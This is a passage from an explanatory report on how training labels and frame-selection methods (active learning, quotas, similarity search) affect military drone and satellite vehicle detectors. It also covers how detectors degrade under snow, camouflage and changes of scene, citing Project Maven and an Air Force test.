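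Finally, the software must record where the label came from, often called its provenance. Lee's database stores the detector versions, the method that produced each label, and whether a person has verified it. A military system would also need to record who made each change, but Lee doesn't list a field for that. A record for the netted vehicle might contain these invented entries.

| Stage | Entry |
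|---|---|
| First suggestion | Detector version 12, "tank", score 0.22, hidden from the operator |
| Operator | Operator A clicked on the vehicle and chose "armored vehicle" |
| Annotator | Annotator B drew the box by hand in frame 301 and searched the whole frame |
| Tracking | Tracker version 3 extended the box to frames 250–420 |
| Second check | Reviewer C removed frames 398–420, where the box had drifted |
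| Status | Approved for training, with all earlier versions kept |

If developers later discover that version 12 often confused netted trucks with tanks, they can find every label that began with its suggestions. They can also find the labels affected by an annotator who misunderstood a class or a tracker that drifted. If the software had stored only the final box, they would have to recheck the entire dataset. The first entry in this record also shows that the detector had proposed the vehicle, so the miss came from a low score.

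### The Augmented Annotation study

Lee's report covers the third phase of a four-phase project for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the U.S. Defense Department. In phase 1, people drew a few boxes and a tracker extended them through the video. Phase 2 turned this method into a prototype. Phase 3 added a detector that suggested the first boxes, and the project trained an improved detector on the verified results. Phase 4 was to deliver the full system to users.

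The videos came from small drones and a remote-controlled car. They showed objects that the organizers had placed on or beside a road, some as small as a key fob. The researchers counted the minutes people spent checking the detector's suggestions and then the tracks.

| Video | Detector | Checking suggestions (minutes) | Checking tracks (minutes) | Labels | Labels per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
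| Earlier drone flights | None | – | – | – | 89 |
| Drone over asphalt, first video | Version 0 | 75 | 135 | 39,799 | 189 |
| Car on asphalt | Version 0 | 33 | 26 | 10,881 | 184 |
| Drone over asphalt, second video | Version 1 | 45 | 58 | 27,257 | 267 |

A little over six hours of human effort produced almost 78,000 labels. The best rate, 267 labels a minute, was three times the rate without a detector. Lee also gives a 66-fold gain over manual work, but nobody labeled these videos by hand for comparison. Lee instead used an estimate of four labels a minute for ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The tracker alone accounts for a gain of about 22-fold, and the detector triples it.

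Even the threefold gain is uncertain. The rate of 89 came from different videos and an earlier version of the system with a different tracker, so the detector may not account for all of the gain. Lee's threefold gain amounts to a saving of about 67%, and other experiments suggest smaller savings when people label still photographs. *IAdet* (2023) found that a model's suggestions cut labeling time by 25% on average, and Tenckhoff and colleagues saved up to 54%.

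The next detector can also learn less from these labels than their number suggests. In the last video, the tracker started from about 140 verified boxes and turned each into roughly 190 labels. Many of those labels show the same object a fraction of a second later. They add some variety in angle and size, but a detector learns much less from 190 views of one key fob than from 190 different key fobs. Lee did not measure how many of the finished labels were wrong.

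The savings depended on a detector that worked on the new video. Version 1, which the team had trained further on asphalt scenes, scored below 1% mean average precision when the objects lay beside a dirt road. Version 0 had scored 6% there, so the extra training had probably reduced its accuracy there. People had to search for the objects themselves, as in phase 1. A detector trained on a mixture of scenes reached 51% on all four videos combined. The team ran out of time for more rounds, so the study doesn't show whether the gains would have continued.

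People became the bottleneck as the detector improved. Lee found that they could concentrate on this work for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and recommended training on some unverified labels, marked with lower confidence. That would remove the bottleneck but let in errors that a reviewer might have caught.

### Marking during a mission and locating afterward

Operators have even less attention to spare than annotators. *Minimizing data requirements for soldier-interactive AI/ML applications through opportunistic sensing* (Lance, Larkin and colleagues, 2020) warns of potentially catastrophic risks if labeling interferes with a soldier's critical tasks. It proposes opportunistic sensing, which takes data from tasks soldiers already perform.

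*Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems* (Tweedell, 2022) describes an attempt at the Army Research Laboratory to get training labels from how a soldier handles a rifle. Software used motion sensors to tell whether the soldier was raising the weapon, aiming at a fixed point, following a moving target or firing, and it was right 95% of the time. A soldier who follows a vehicle through the sights has roughly shown where it is. But the 95% applies only to recognizing the soldier's action, and someone still has to identify what was in the sights and draw a box around it.

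John Choi and colleagues tested a way to split labeling between a mission and a later review. During a simulated mission, ten participants only had to mark the video frames in which targets of three classes first appeared. In a short after-action review, when there was time for more precise work, they went back to those frames and marked where the targets were. The *Front Matter* (2021) of a conference volume on military AI lists a paper by Chou Hung, Choi and three others, which is probably the full account of the experiment.

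The researchers took a detector trained on one class of target and retrained it on examples of a new class that participants had collected. With as few as eight images, it reached an average precision of 85.6 under the lenient overlap rule and an average recall of 42.5 on unseen images of the new class. Researchers usually average recall over stricter overlap rules as well, so the detector probably found most targets but drew loose boxes. Ten minutes of retraining gave an average precision of 58.3 and an average recall of 27.5.

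The researchers also made 192 times as many training images by covering parts of the originals at random. This improved the ratio of correct detections to false alarms and helped with small and partly hidden targets. In those tests average precision ranged from 80 to 100, and average recall was about 80. The extra images can teach a detector to cope with a hidden wheel or turret, but they still come from the same few scenes.

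This is good evidence that a few corrections can introduce a new class quickly, but weaker evidence about how well this would work on a real mission. The ten participants worked in a simulation, with less danger and confusion than a drone crew faces. They were also assigned to mark frames, whereas the ideal is to use only what soldiers already do. Targets they didn't notice never reached the review. The scores cover only the new class, so they don't measure whether the detector could still find the old one.

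### Feedback without retraining

Even ten minutes of retraining produces a new model that someone has to test. Some systems instead let users change the results immediately without changing the model, but the edited system may still behave differently from the version testers approved.

One method is to revise a text description. An open-vocabulary detector accepts its classes as ordinary text and does not have a fixed list. It converts the text into a series of numbers called an embedding, converts each image region into another, and scores the region by how closely the two match. A soldier who types "tank" may therefore also get water tanks and fish tanks. Kim, Karker and colleagues (2025), in *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions*, built a tool at Draper, an American research laboratory, that lets users add useful features and subtract unwanted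 ones. For subtraction, the tool computes:

new embedding = original embedding − 0.3 × average of the unwanted embeddings

Six users started with "a jet plane" and tried to make the detector find fighter jets among other aircraft in 75 images. Adding written features made the average result slightly worse in all three rounds. Even sensible changes could lower the score, as happened when one user added "sharp-pointed nose head" and another subtracted "airline company logo".

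The users did better when the tool listed words it associated with their description and let them remove irrelevant ones, such as "another" and "reminds". This took as little as five to ten seconds and raised mean average precision from 14.9 to 17.5 at best. All six users removed the same words, so their results amount to a single trial. In a further test, they combined removing words with their own written changes, and the average gain was similar, at 13% to 15% of the starting score. The test images contained only 41 fighter jets, so these gains may come from just a few detections.

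Revising text can fix an ambiguous or overly broad description, but it can't supply visual knowledge that the model lacks. Kim and colleagues also tried a second detector, YOLO-World, which made no correct detections in this test, and the feedback did not help.

Users can supply some of that knowledge by giving the system labeled examples. In *Online Learning via Memory*, a Microsoft study, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2024) left the detector unchanged and added a bank of stored images. The detector proposes boxes, and software compares each one with the stored objects, looking first at images of similar scenes. It gives the box the class of the closest match, or discards the box if nothing is close enough. Adding or removing an example changes the next result.

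This method can correct a wrong class and remove some false alarms. It may also recover a weak detection, because the final score combines the detector's score with the similarity to the stored example. Jian and colleagues weighted the two at 0.2 and 0.8 for one detector. With those weights, if a stored example had a similarity of 0.9 to the netted vehicle, the vehicle's score would rise from 0.22 to about 0.76 (0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.9), and the operator would see the box.

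The method can't help where the detector proposes no box, and in one test it helped little until the boxes were good. Jian and colleagues tested it on aerial images with 18 classes, using an open-vocabulary detector trained mainly on everyday scenes. With ten stored images per class, mean average precision rose only from 0.8 to 1.2. It reached 12.7 with the same stored images when the boxes came from a detector already trained, in the ordinary way, on labeled images from that aerial collection.

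*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) compared corrections of false alarms with corrections of misses. The system tested inspects factory products and stores small image patches of normal products. When an inspector rejects a false alarm, the system adds the unfamiliar patches from that image to the store. Starting from ten normal images, such corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a system with a full set of normal images. They improved results significantly for 12 of 15 product categories and harmed none. The researchers simulated the inspector from known answers, so it never made a mistake.

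Correcting false alarms produced the entire gain. For a missed defect, the software removed stored patches that resembled it, which had almost no effect. This pattern may not carry over to the battlefield, where backgrounds vary far more than on a production line and the system looks for vehicles rather than for anything abnormal. If it does, editing stored examples may be enough to correct a false alarm caused by a palm tree, but a missed vehicle will usually require an annotator and retraining.

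## How are frames chosen for annotation?

An hour of drone video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi, 2026) reports labeling tests that took an average of four seconds per box and one second to move to the next image. At that speed, an annotator would need 390 hours to label three vehicles in every frame of that hour. Most of the effort would go into nearly identical frames. In practice, most frames contain no military vehicle.

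Labeling defense imagery often requires military experts, who are few and spend most of their time on operations, according to *Active learning for object detection in high-resolution satellite images* (Goupilleau, Ceillier and Corbineau, 2021). Active learning tries to save their time by letting an algorithm choose which images they should label next. The alternative is to draw images at random, which takes almost no effort and worked better than the algorithm in some of the tests below.

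### Removing near-duplicates

Developers usually reduce the number of video frames before any algorithm ranks them. *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection* (2026), a study of small drones in thermal video, took evenly spaced frames from every training recording, reducing 31,192 frames to 2,756. *LRDDv3* (2026), a dataset of drones filmed at long range, kept five frames a second and dropped clips in which the drone hardly moved.

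When frames are sampled at even intervals, a drone that hovers over one field for an hour fills the training set with similar images of that field. *BLUE* (2026), a study of automated driving, addresses the same problem in footage from cars waiting at red lights. A model computes an embedding for each frame, and software compares neighboring frames by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The software treats a run of frames with similarities of at least 0.99 as redundant. From a run of *L* frames, it keeps √*L*, rounded up, with a minimum of two. At 30 frames per second, a minute of hovering would shrink from 1,800 frames to 43. The method reduced the driving dataset by about 15%.

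A truck pulling out of a tree line may change a wide drone frame so little that the similarity stays above 0.99. But 43 frames a minute is one every 1.4 seconds, so a truck that stays in view for a few seconds will still appear in at least one.

### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling sends annotators the images on which the detector's scores are least decisive. A common measure is entropy. For a yes-or-no class with score *p*, it is:

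*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy of a detection score, measured in bits, is 0 for a score of 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 for a score of 0.5. A box with a score of 0.55 has an entropy of 0.99 bits and a box with a score of 0.97 has 0.19, so the first goes to the annotator. With more than two classes, software sums −*p* log₂(*p*) over all classes.

In the drone example, the netted vehicle scored 0.22 and the decoy 0.78, so both have an entropy of 0.76 bits. Entropy can therefore pick out the netted vehicle even though the operator's display hides it, if the selection software reads the scores before the display threshold removes the weak ones. Entropy is low whenever a score is close to 0 or 1, so if the vehicle had scored 0.02, it would have only 0.14 bits, less than a truck the detector is sure of.

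The method also needs accurate uncertainty estimates to find useful images, as Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) stress in *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*. Gonthier (2025), in *Operational Change Detection for Geographical Information*, a review for mapping agencies, notes that deep learning models are often overconfident. If the detector gave a new type of decoy a confidence score of 0.97, ranking by entropy would put its image near the bottom of the list, even though it would be among the most useful to label.

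### From box scores to a frame score

Annotators label whole frames, so software has to combine the boxes in each frame into one number. How it combines them matters a good deal, as these three invented frames show.

| Frame | Sum (bits) | Maximum (bits) | Mean (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: twelve trucks, each at 0.97 | 2.33 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| B: one object at 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| C: twelve trucks at 0.97, one object at 0.55 | 3.33 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

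The sum ranks the truck park in frame A above frame B, although the detector has little left to learn from those trucks. It favors crowded frames, which also take longest to label. At Mirzaee's speeds, frame C takes 53 seconds and frame B takes 5. The maximum ranks B and C equally and ignores how many uncertain objects a frame has. The mean gives the odd object in frame C little weight because it also averages in a dozen easy ones. A compromise is to average only the few most uncertain boxes. With the top three, frame C scores 0.46.

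Burges, Ambrozio Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *Active Learning Meets Foundation Models* that, when starting from very few labels, selecting images by summed entropy did worse than random selection on all five collections of overhead images they tested. At that stage the detector is poor, and so are the scores meant to measure its uncertainty.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to run several detectors on the same frame and look for boxes on which they disagree. Suppose two detectors both score a blurred shape at 0.5, but one scores a freshly painted vehicle at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The average score is 0.5 in both cases, with an entropy of 1 bit. Subtracting the average of the detectors' individual entropies separates the cases, leaving 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the blur and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the vehicle. More labels may never settle what the blur is, but at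 least one detector is badly wrong about the vehicle, and a label can correct it.

Running several detectors takes more computing time. A version that needs less runs one detector several times with parts of it randomly switched off. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a production system for choosing driving images, so the approach is practical at scale. But detectors trained on the same labels may make the same mistakes, and so agree when they are wrong.

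Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Generative Verification*, try to avoid this by using a second model to check the detector's class. This model receives only the pixels inside a predicted box, without the detector's confidence, and predicts the class ten times from different random starting points. Software then measures how far these answers are from the detector's class, so a confident false alarm goes to the top of the list. On a large collection of everyday photographs, the method scored about one point of mAP higher than the next best method after each of two rounds of selection.

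That lead needs some discounting because Zhang and Gong's detector was 0.27 points ahead of the same rival's before any selection. They also took the rivals' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, and they found that results for the same method differ by about 0.4 points from paper to paper.

### Selection for diversity and mixed methods

Uncertain frames tend to resemble one another. If the detector has trouble with a truck half under a bridge in one frame, it probably will in the next 50, and uncertainty sampling may send all of them to annotators. Diversity sampling selects images unlike those already labeled. In the core-set method, a model computes an embedding for each image, and software repeatedly adds the unlabeled image farthest from its nearest labeled neighbor until the list is full. This spreads the labels over many scenes, but it can also select unusual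 images that may not improve detection of tanks, such as a frame with rain on the lens.

Mixed methods use both criteria, usually by shortlisting uncertain images and then choosing a varied set from them. Imbert, Dashyan and colleagues (2022) at Preligens, a French company, developed one for finding aircraft in satellite images. In *Improving performance of aircraft detection in satellite imagery*, they report results that were better than or competitive with other methods. Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Performance-guided Reinforced Active Learning for Object Detection*, object that neither criterion directly tracks the accuracy of the next detector, which is what developers care about. They train a selection program by rewarding it for gains in mAP.

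### A mixed algorithm, step by step

*Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (Zhang, Zumbrun and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed method for overhead imagery, funded by the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory. The method builds on that of Burges and colleagues and uses three large models that other groups had already trained on broad collections of images.

1. A model called UPN proposes boxes around anything that looks like an object, whatever its class. A second model, SAM2, traces the object's outline, and software tightens the box around it. This produces a set of reference boxes and happens only once for each image.
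2. Developers train a first detector on a small labeled set.
3. The detector processes every unlabeled image. Software pairs its boxes with the reference boxes so that they overlap as well as possible, and calculates an uncertainty for each pair: *u* = 1 − 2*cm*/(*c* + *m*). Here *c* is the detector's confidence and *m* is how well the two boxes agree, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The image's score is the average of its most uncertain pairs, for example the top ten.
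4. If annotators can label *n* images in this round, the software makes a shortlist several times longer from the most uncertain images. Burges and colleagues used a factor of six.
5. A third model, DINOv2, computes an embedding for each object on the shortlist. Software measures how far the object is from typical labeled examples of the same class, and gives a high score to images with unfamiliar objects. It subtracts a penalty for tiny fragments and duplicate boxes, which would otherwise pass for variety, and chooses the *n* images with the highest scores.
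6. Annotators open these images with boxes already drawn. The shape comes from the reference box and the class from the detector. They correct the boxes, developers train the detector further on the enlarged set, and the process returns to step 3 until the labeling budget runs out.

The formula in step 3 gives high uncertainty when either number is low. A confident box that fits its reference box well (*c* = 0.9, *m* = 0.9) scores 0.10, and one that fits badly (*m* = 0.3) scores 0.55. A box with very low confidence around a clear outline (*c* = 0.05, *m* = 0.9) scores 0.91, but its entropy is only 0.29 bits. So if the software keeps such low-confidence boxes, this method is more likely than entropy to send a faintly detected vehicle to an annotator.

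### Results on aerial imagery

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets: DIOR, which has varied objects and scenes; HRSC2016, which has ships; DOTAv2, where many objects are 10 pixels across or smaller; and FAIR1M, which has fine-grained classes. They compared it with entropy, the core-set method, the method of Burges and colleagues, and two other mixed methods. Their most detailed results are for DIOR, where they also tested random selection. The table gives mAP for each number of labeled images, with the spread between runs in the last column. The row for Burges and colleagues comes from their own paper.

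| Selection method | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 ± 0.7 |
| Entropy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 ± 1.1 |
| Burges and colleagues | 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 10.7 ± 0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, uncertainty step only | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.0 ± 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, full method | 1.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 11.3 ± 0.6 |

Both papers print identical figures for random selection and entropy, including the spreads, so these figures are one set of measurements, not independent confirmation. The full method beats random selection by far more than the spread. It beats the method of Burges and colleagues by 0.6 points at 300 images, which is about the size of the spread and may be chance.

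Most of the gain came from the diversity step. At 300 images, the uncertainty step alone scored 2.0 points above random selection, and the diversity step added another 5.3. But a diversity step does not always help. When Zhang and colleagues replaced theirs with an older one, DivProto, the result fell to 1.4, well below random selection.

The other collections were less favorable. On DOTAv2, an older mixed method called PPAL was slightly better at the largest budget. The method from Burges and colleagues also scored lower than PPAL there, with 7.9 against 9.2. On ships their method scored 50.5, followed by random selection with 47.8, which beat all the other published methods.

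Mirzaee and colleagues studied how to choose the first batch, when no trained detector exists and developers usually choose at random. They used a ready-made open-vocabulary detector to describe regions of each image, grouped the regions into clusters, and chose 50 images whose regions were spread evenly over the clusters. They compared this batch with a random one, using the same uncertainty method to add 10 images to each in every later round. On NWPU VHR-10, a ten-class set of aerial images, the evenly spread batch led by 6.6 points in the first round, 7.9 in the third, and 0.5 in the fifth, which used 90 images. On photographs of aquarium animals, the lead fell from 3.9 points to 1.2. A varied first batch gives developers a usable detector sooner, but the advantage soon shrinks.

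### How much labeling do these methods save?

On DIOR, the full method of Zhang and colleagues scored 4.7 mAP with 50 images, while random selection scored 4.0 mAP with 300. Both scores are too low for field use. The experiment shows that careful selection helps a detector get started, but not that developers of a working detector would need only a sixth of the labels.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. At 300 images, the full method scores almost nine times as high as entropy-based selection, but less than three times as high as random selection. A paper that compares a new method only with other algorithms can therefore report a large gain even when those algorithms do worse than random selection.

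Most of these studies measure annotation effort in images, although an annotator's time depends more on the number of boxes. Mirzaee and colleagues tried a version that blacked out the parts of each image where their model found little sign of an object. It started 8 points below random selection when effort was measured in images, but was about 11% better when effort was measured in objects, because the blacked-out images contained fewer objects to label. Liao, Xu and colleagues have people label selected boxes and a model fill in the other labels, which they describe as more cost-effective than having people label whole images. They send people more objects from rare classes, because early models do well only on common ones. Labeling only selected boxes is risky for hidden vehicles, because nobody searches the rest of the frame.

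Burges and colleagues measured time directly by having eight experts each spend 50 minutes labeling roofless buildings in overhead images. Those who used the full system produced 12% more boxes than those who had random images and ordinary suggestions (235 against 209), and the resulting detector was more accurate, with an average precision of 0.34 against 0.28. This gain is more believable than the sixfold one, though it comes from only eight people. The system also supplied better suggested boxes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the choice of images.

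Results also vary a lot between runs. In the fifth round on NWPU VHR-10, detectors that began with random images averaged 56.4 with a spread of 10.7 points, so a single run could have put either method far ahead. Results also depend on the test images. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues trained detectors on driving images chosen by five selection methods and tested them on 100 subsets of one validation set. The ranking of the methods changed substantially from subset to subset, and changed again on a dataset with different scenes. Repeating such comparisons takes a lot of computing, since training one detector on driving data can take up to 282 hours of processor time.

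None of these tests closely resembles a changing mission. Researchers start with a fixed, correctly labeled collection, hide the labels, and reveal them for the images the algorithm selects. No new imagery arrives, and no opponent repaints its equipment. *Graph-based Active Learning for Semi-supervised Classification of SAR Data* (2022) did use military vehicles, with ten types in 6,874 radar images, but the software only had to name the vehicle in each image, not find it.

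Zhang and Gong also found their largest advantage in the early rounds. An armed force retraining a mature detector on familiar ground should therefore expect a smaller gain than these papers report. The methods probably help more when a new theater or class of vehicle puts developers back near the beginning.

### Vehicles that get no box

Now suppose the drone films a second armored vehicle under a net, alone in a field, and the detector draws no box at all, not even a weak one. A frame's entropy is summed over its boxes, so this frame scores zero, and every frame with a woodpile the detector is unsure about ranks above it. If annotators can label 500 frames a week and the drones record more than 500 of those woodpile frames, nobody will open this one. The vehicle will stay out of the training set, and later versions of the detector may keep missing it.

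More refined scores don't solve this. Zhang and Gong acknowledge that their score doesn't cover missed objects, because their second model examines only the pixels inside the detector's boxes. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, UPN and SAM2 might produce a reference box for the netted vehicle, but the uncertainty step leaves out any reference box that matches none of the detector's boxes. The method can show such boxes to an annotator as objects to confirm, which would help, but only after the image has been selected because of something else in it.

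Burges and colleagues propose an image for annotation only if the detector and the outlining model have both found the same object in it. This filter is reasonable because many overhead images are empty, and labeling those teaches a new detector little. PPAL did badly on the roofless buildings because it selected so many empty images. But the software can't distinguish an empty image from one in which the detector missed every object, so the filter removes both.

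Burges and colleagues found that their outlining model worked best on objects with clear edges and did poorly on small vehicles and on structures with ambiguous boundaries. Camouflage nets are designed to break up clear edges, so the model would probably do poorly on objects under them too. The blackout method of Mirzaee and colleagues would be even worse, because it would probably black out the part of the image with the net.

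A vehicle that the detector misses is more likely to be labeled if the same frame contains another object that the detector is uncertain about, such as a truck. The software may select the frame because of the truck, and an annotator who searches the whole frame can find both. Selection by disagreement can also pick the frame if a second detector, trained on different data, draws a box around the missed vehicle. Selection for diversity may pick the frame because the background is unfamiliar, but a vehicle a few pixels wide hardly changes the embedding of a whole image. Small, well-hidden vehicles that appear alone in a frame are therefore the most likely to stay unlabeled.

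### Random, geographic and seasonal quotas

The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the labeling budget for frames drawn at random, so that every frame has some chance of selection regardless of the detector's output. Annotators have to search each of these frames completely, preferably before seeing the detector's boxes, because otherwise they can easily miss the same objects the detector missed. Sampling should also select a recording first and then a frame within it, or a few long flights over one place will supply most of the sample.

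Random quotas collect rare objects slowly. If one frame in 1,000 contains a netted vehicle, 300 random frames have a 26% chance of including at least one, and it takes about 3,000 to raise the chance to 95%. The quota can produce a first example, which is enough to start a search for more, but it will not produce a large training set of netted vehicles. Random frames are also useful for measuring the detector's performance, because frames chosen by an algorithm are a poor sample for that purpose.

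Geographic and seasonal quotas set a minimum number of frames for each area and time of year. If a mountain sector supplies 2% of the video, 200 random frames will include about four from it, too few to learn much from. A quota of 20 frames for each combination of four areas and four seasons requires 320 frames. Gonthier gives reasons to expect such quotas to help: models for overhead imagery often transfer poorly between places, dates and sensors, and vegetation looks different from season to season. Developers could add quotas for sensor type or time of day, but each new category multiplies the number of frames needed. Quotas also cover only the differences that someone has thought of, so they don't ensure that frames showing a new kind of net are chosen.

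The studies above did not test quotas like these, so how much of the budget to reserve is a matter of judgment. A unit that has just moved to a new area has reason to reserve more, since its detector's scores are least reliable there.

### Searching for more of a known miss

After an operator or annotator finds one missed vehicle, software can look for others like it by computing an embedding of the image region containing the vehicle and searching the archive for regions with similar embeddings. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, designed for rare events. Its developers argued that selecting images by uncertainty or diversity may miss rare classes. *Earth AI* (2025) also presents retrieval from a few examples as a way to improve detection in overhead images when a text description is too ambiguous.

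A search for missed vehicles has to cover the entire frame. If the software compares only regions where the detector drew a box, it will miss the same vehicles again. Developers can cut each frame into overlapping tiles and compute an embedding for every tile, which takes more computing and storage but no extra labeling. Many of the matches will be bushes and tarpaulins, which are also worth labeling as examples of background.

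People can also choose frames themselves. *VILOD* (Holm, 2025), a master's thesis, presents a tool that maps a dataset with similar images close together and shows the detector's uncertainty and the algorithm's suggestions. In a small comparison, a person who combined all this information produced a better detector than automatic uncertainty sampling did. An analyst who knows that a brigade has just received new nets could use such a map to pick frames of tree lines near the brigade's last known position, including frames in which the detector found nothing.

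## When does a fielded detector need retraining, and what can retraining break?

A fielded detector stays the same until someone replaces it, but the scenes it processes keep changing. Snow falls, an armored brigade arrives, or an army starts using a civilian truck. Any of these changes can make the detector less reliable, but each calls for different labels, so developers need to find out what has changed before they order new ones.

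### Changes in imagery, mix and meaning

*The imagery changes* when familiar objects look different to the camera. Snow covers a tank, leaves close over a track, or a unit replaces an ordinary camera with a thermal one. The old labels are still correct, but developers need new labels of the same classes in the new conditions. They also need frames of the new background that annotators have searched fully, so that the detector learns what snow looks like with nothing under it. The cause can be as small as water on a lens. Manson told Hendrix that ocean spray on the lens of an uncrewed boat could interrupt an algorithm tracking a ship, a problem that a wiper might solve better than new labels.

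*The mix changes* when objects look the same as before but appear in different proportions. Suppose a detector finds 80% of tanks and wrongly marks 5% of trucks as tanks. Among 500 tanks and 500 trucks, it makes 400 correct tank detections and 25 false alarms, a precision of 94%. Later, the area holds 50 tanks and 950 trucks. The same detector now makes 40 correct detections and about 48 false alarms, so its precision drops to 46%, while its recall stays at 80%.

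Developers can often correct for this without retraining. They need complete labels for a random sample of current frames, which shows how common each kind of vehicle has become. If the scores were true probabilities under the old mix, software can then adjust them:

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of tanks to trucks ÷ old ratio)

A "tank" score of 0.78 means odds of about 3.5 to 1. When the ratio of tanks to trucks falls from 1:1 to 1:19, the odds fall to about 0.19 to 1, which is a probability of 0.16. At most display thresholds, the box would disappear. This adjustment works only for classes the detector was trained on. If the arriving brigade brings a new type of launcher, developers need training labels for it.

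*The meaning changes* when the same appearance calls for a different label. Suppose an army begins to carry ammunition in a truck model that annotators have always labeled "civilian truck". Thousands of old labels are now wrong for that theater, and new labels would contradict them. Developers must decide where and from what date the new meaning applies, then relabel or remove the old examples. If the military and civilian trucks look identical from above, a detector can't learn to separate them, however many labels it is trained on. The class should then be "truck", and an analyst who knows which depot the truck came from can judge its use.

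Maven's algorithms faced several changes at once in Ukraine in 2022. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, Manson recalls that they were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, adds that they struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Such a tank looks different and is no longer a threat. Annotators need a rule for whether to label it "tank", "destroyed tank" or nothing, and it takes much less work to write that rule before they start labeling than after.

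### Maven's losses in snow

The best-known accuracy figures for a fielded military detector come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. As repeated by York (2024) in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which also summarizes the Bloomberg report, says that Maven's training data emphasized deserts and that its success rate dropped in other environments.

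The fall from 60% to 30% is large, but these summaries don't give the number of images. They also don't explain whether the 60% accounts for tanks the detector missed or only for the labels on the boxes it drew, and they give no figure for soldiers in snow. Snow presumably hides tanks from people too, so comparing Maven's 30% with the soldiers' 84% would exaggerate the detector's disadvantage. The figures are at least two years old and are better evidence of how badly a desert-trained detector can do in winter than of how Maven performs today.

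Some accuracy lost in a new place can be recovered quickly. In an earlier report, Defense One (2017) described Maven's first trials on drone video in the Middle East. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time a few days in, and about 80% just over a week in, after a handful of updates. Nobody said whether both figures came from the same footage, so easier video may account for part of the gain. The figures also cover different objects from Bloomberg's, so they do not imply that Maven got worse between 2017 and 2024.

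### The Air Force's 25% result

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

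The 90% in the headline is the confidence the program assigned to its answers during the test, not an accuracy that the Air Force had expected or measured earlier. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and considered this more worrying than the low accuracy. Defense One reports that the program had done well in perfect conditions but gives no figure, so the size of the drop is unknown. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the test which of them lowered the accuracy.

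Military Times later described the 25% as a result "in real conditions", but Defense One describes an experiment and doesn't mention operational use. The test does show that high scores don't prove that a detector still works. Simpson blamed the training data, and the obvious remedy was to label overhead images of missiles from the second sensor. Such images can be hard to get. Defense One notes that armed forces may have a lot of one type of data and very little of any other, because the other types had no use on the battlefield.

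### Recent measurements of place, weather and camouflage

A change of place sharply reduced a model's accuracy in a test on radar images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) used a collection with 40 types of vehicle, and the model only had to name the vehicle in each image. It was right 96.8% of the time in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% of the time in new ones.

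The model lost accuracy in new scenes partly because it could rely on the background. With the vehicle blacked out, a network could still name the right type 63.3% of the time in familiar scenes, about 25 times as often as by guessing. Blacking out the background instead raised accuracy in new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%, but most of the loss remained.

After a unit moves, the choice of frames to label affects what the next detector learns. If all the labeled launchers are in forests and all the labeled trucks are on roads, the detector may learn to call any vehicle in a forest a launcher. Labeling each class in several places makes the background less useful for telling them apart.

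Weather mainly causes detectors to miss objects. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested detectors for small drones in the sky, using artificial scenes that differed only in weather or season. Snow raised the share of drones that the detectors missed by 15.8 percentage points, and fog raised it by 12.7. The share of detections that were false hardly changed. If vehicle detectors behave the same way, operators will reject about as many boxes in winter as in summer and may notice nothing wrong. Developers would then most need labels for the vehicles that the detector missed, which ordinary corrections seldom supply.

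Thermal cameras depend less on daylight, but they don't remove the problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial differences in sensor, place, weather and time of day, both between and within infrared drone datasets. *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses the Nordic Vehicle Dataset, which contains ordinary drone video with varying snow depth and cloud cover. Developers could use footage like this to test a detector before its first winter.

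The clearest figure for altered vehicles is still the drop from 86.6 to 60.4 mAP that Stein and colleagues measured under netting. It comes from 141 images of netted vehicles, about 20 for each type. They also collected 93 images of vehicles under foliage and 69 under multispectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, but they could find images of multispectral camouflage for only four vehicle types. A developer who wanted to retrain on such camouflage would face the same shortage.

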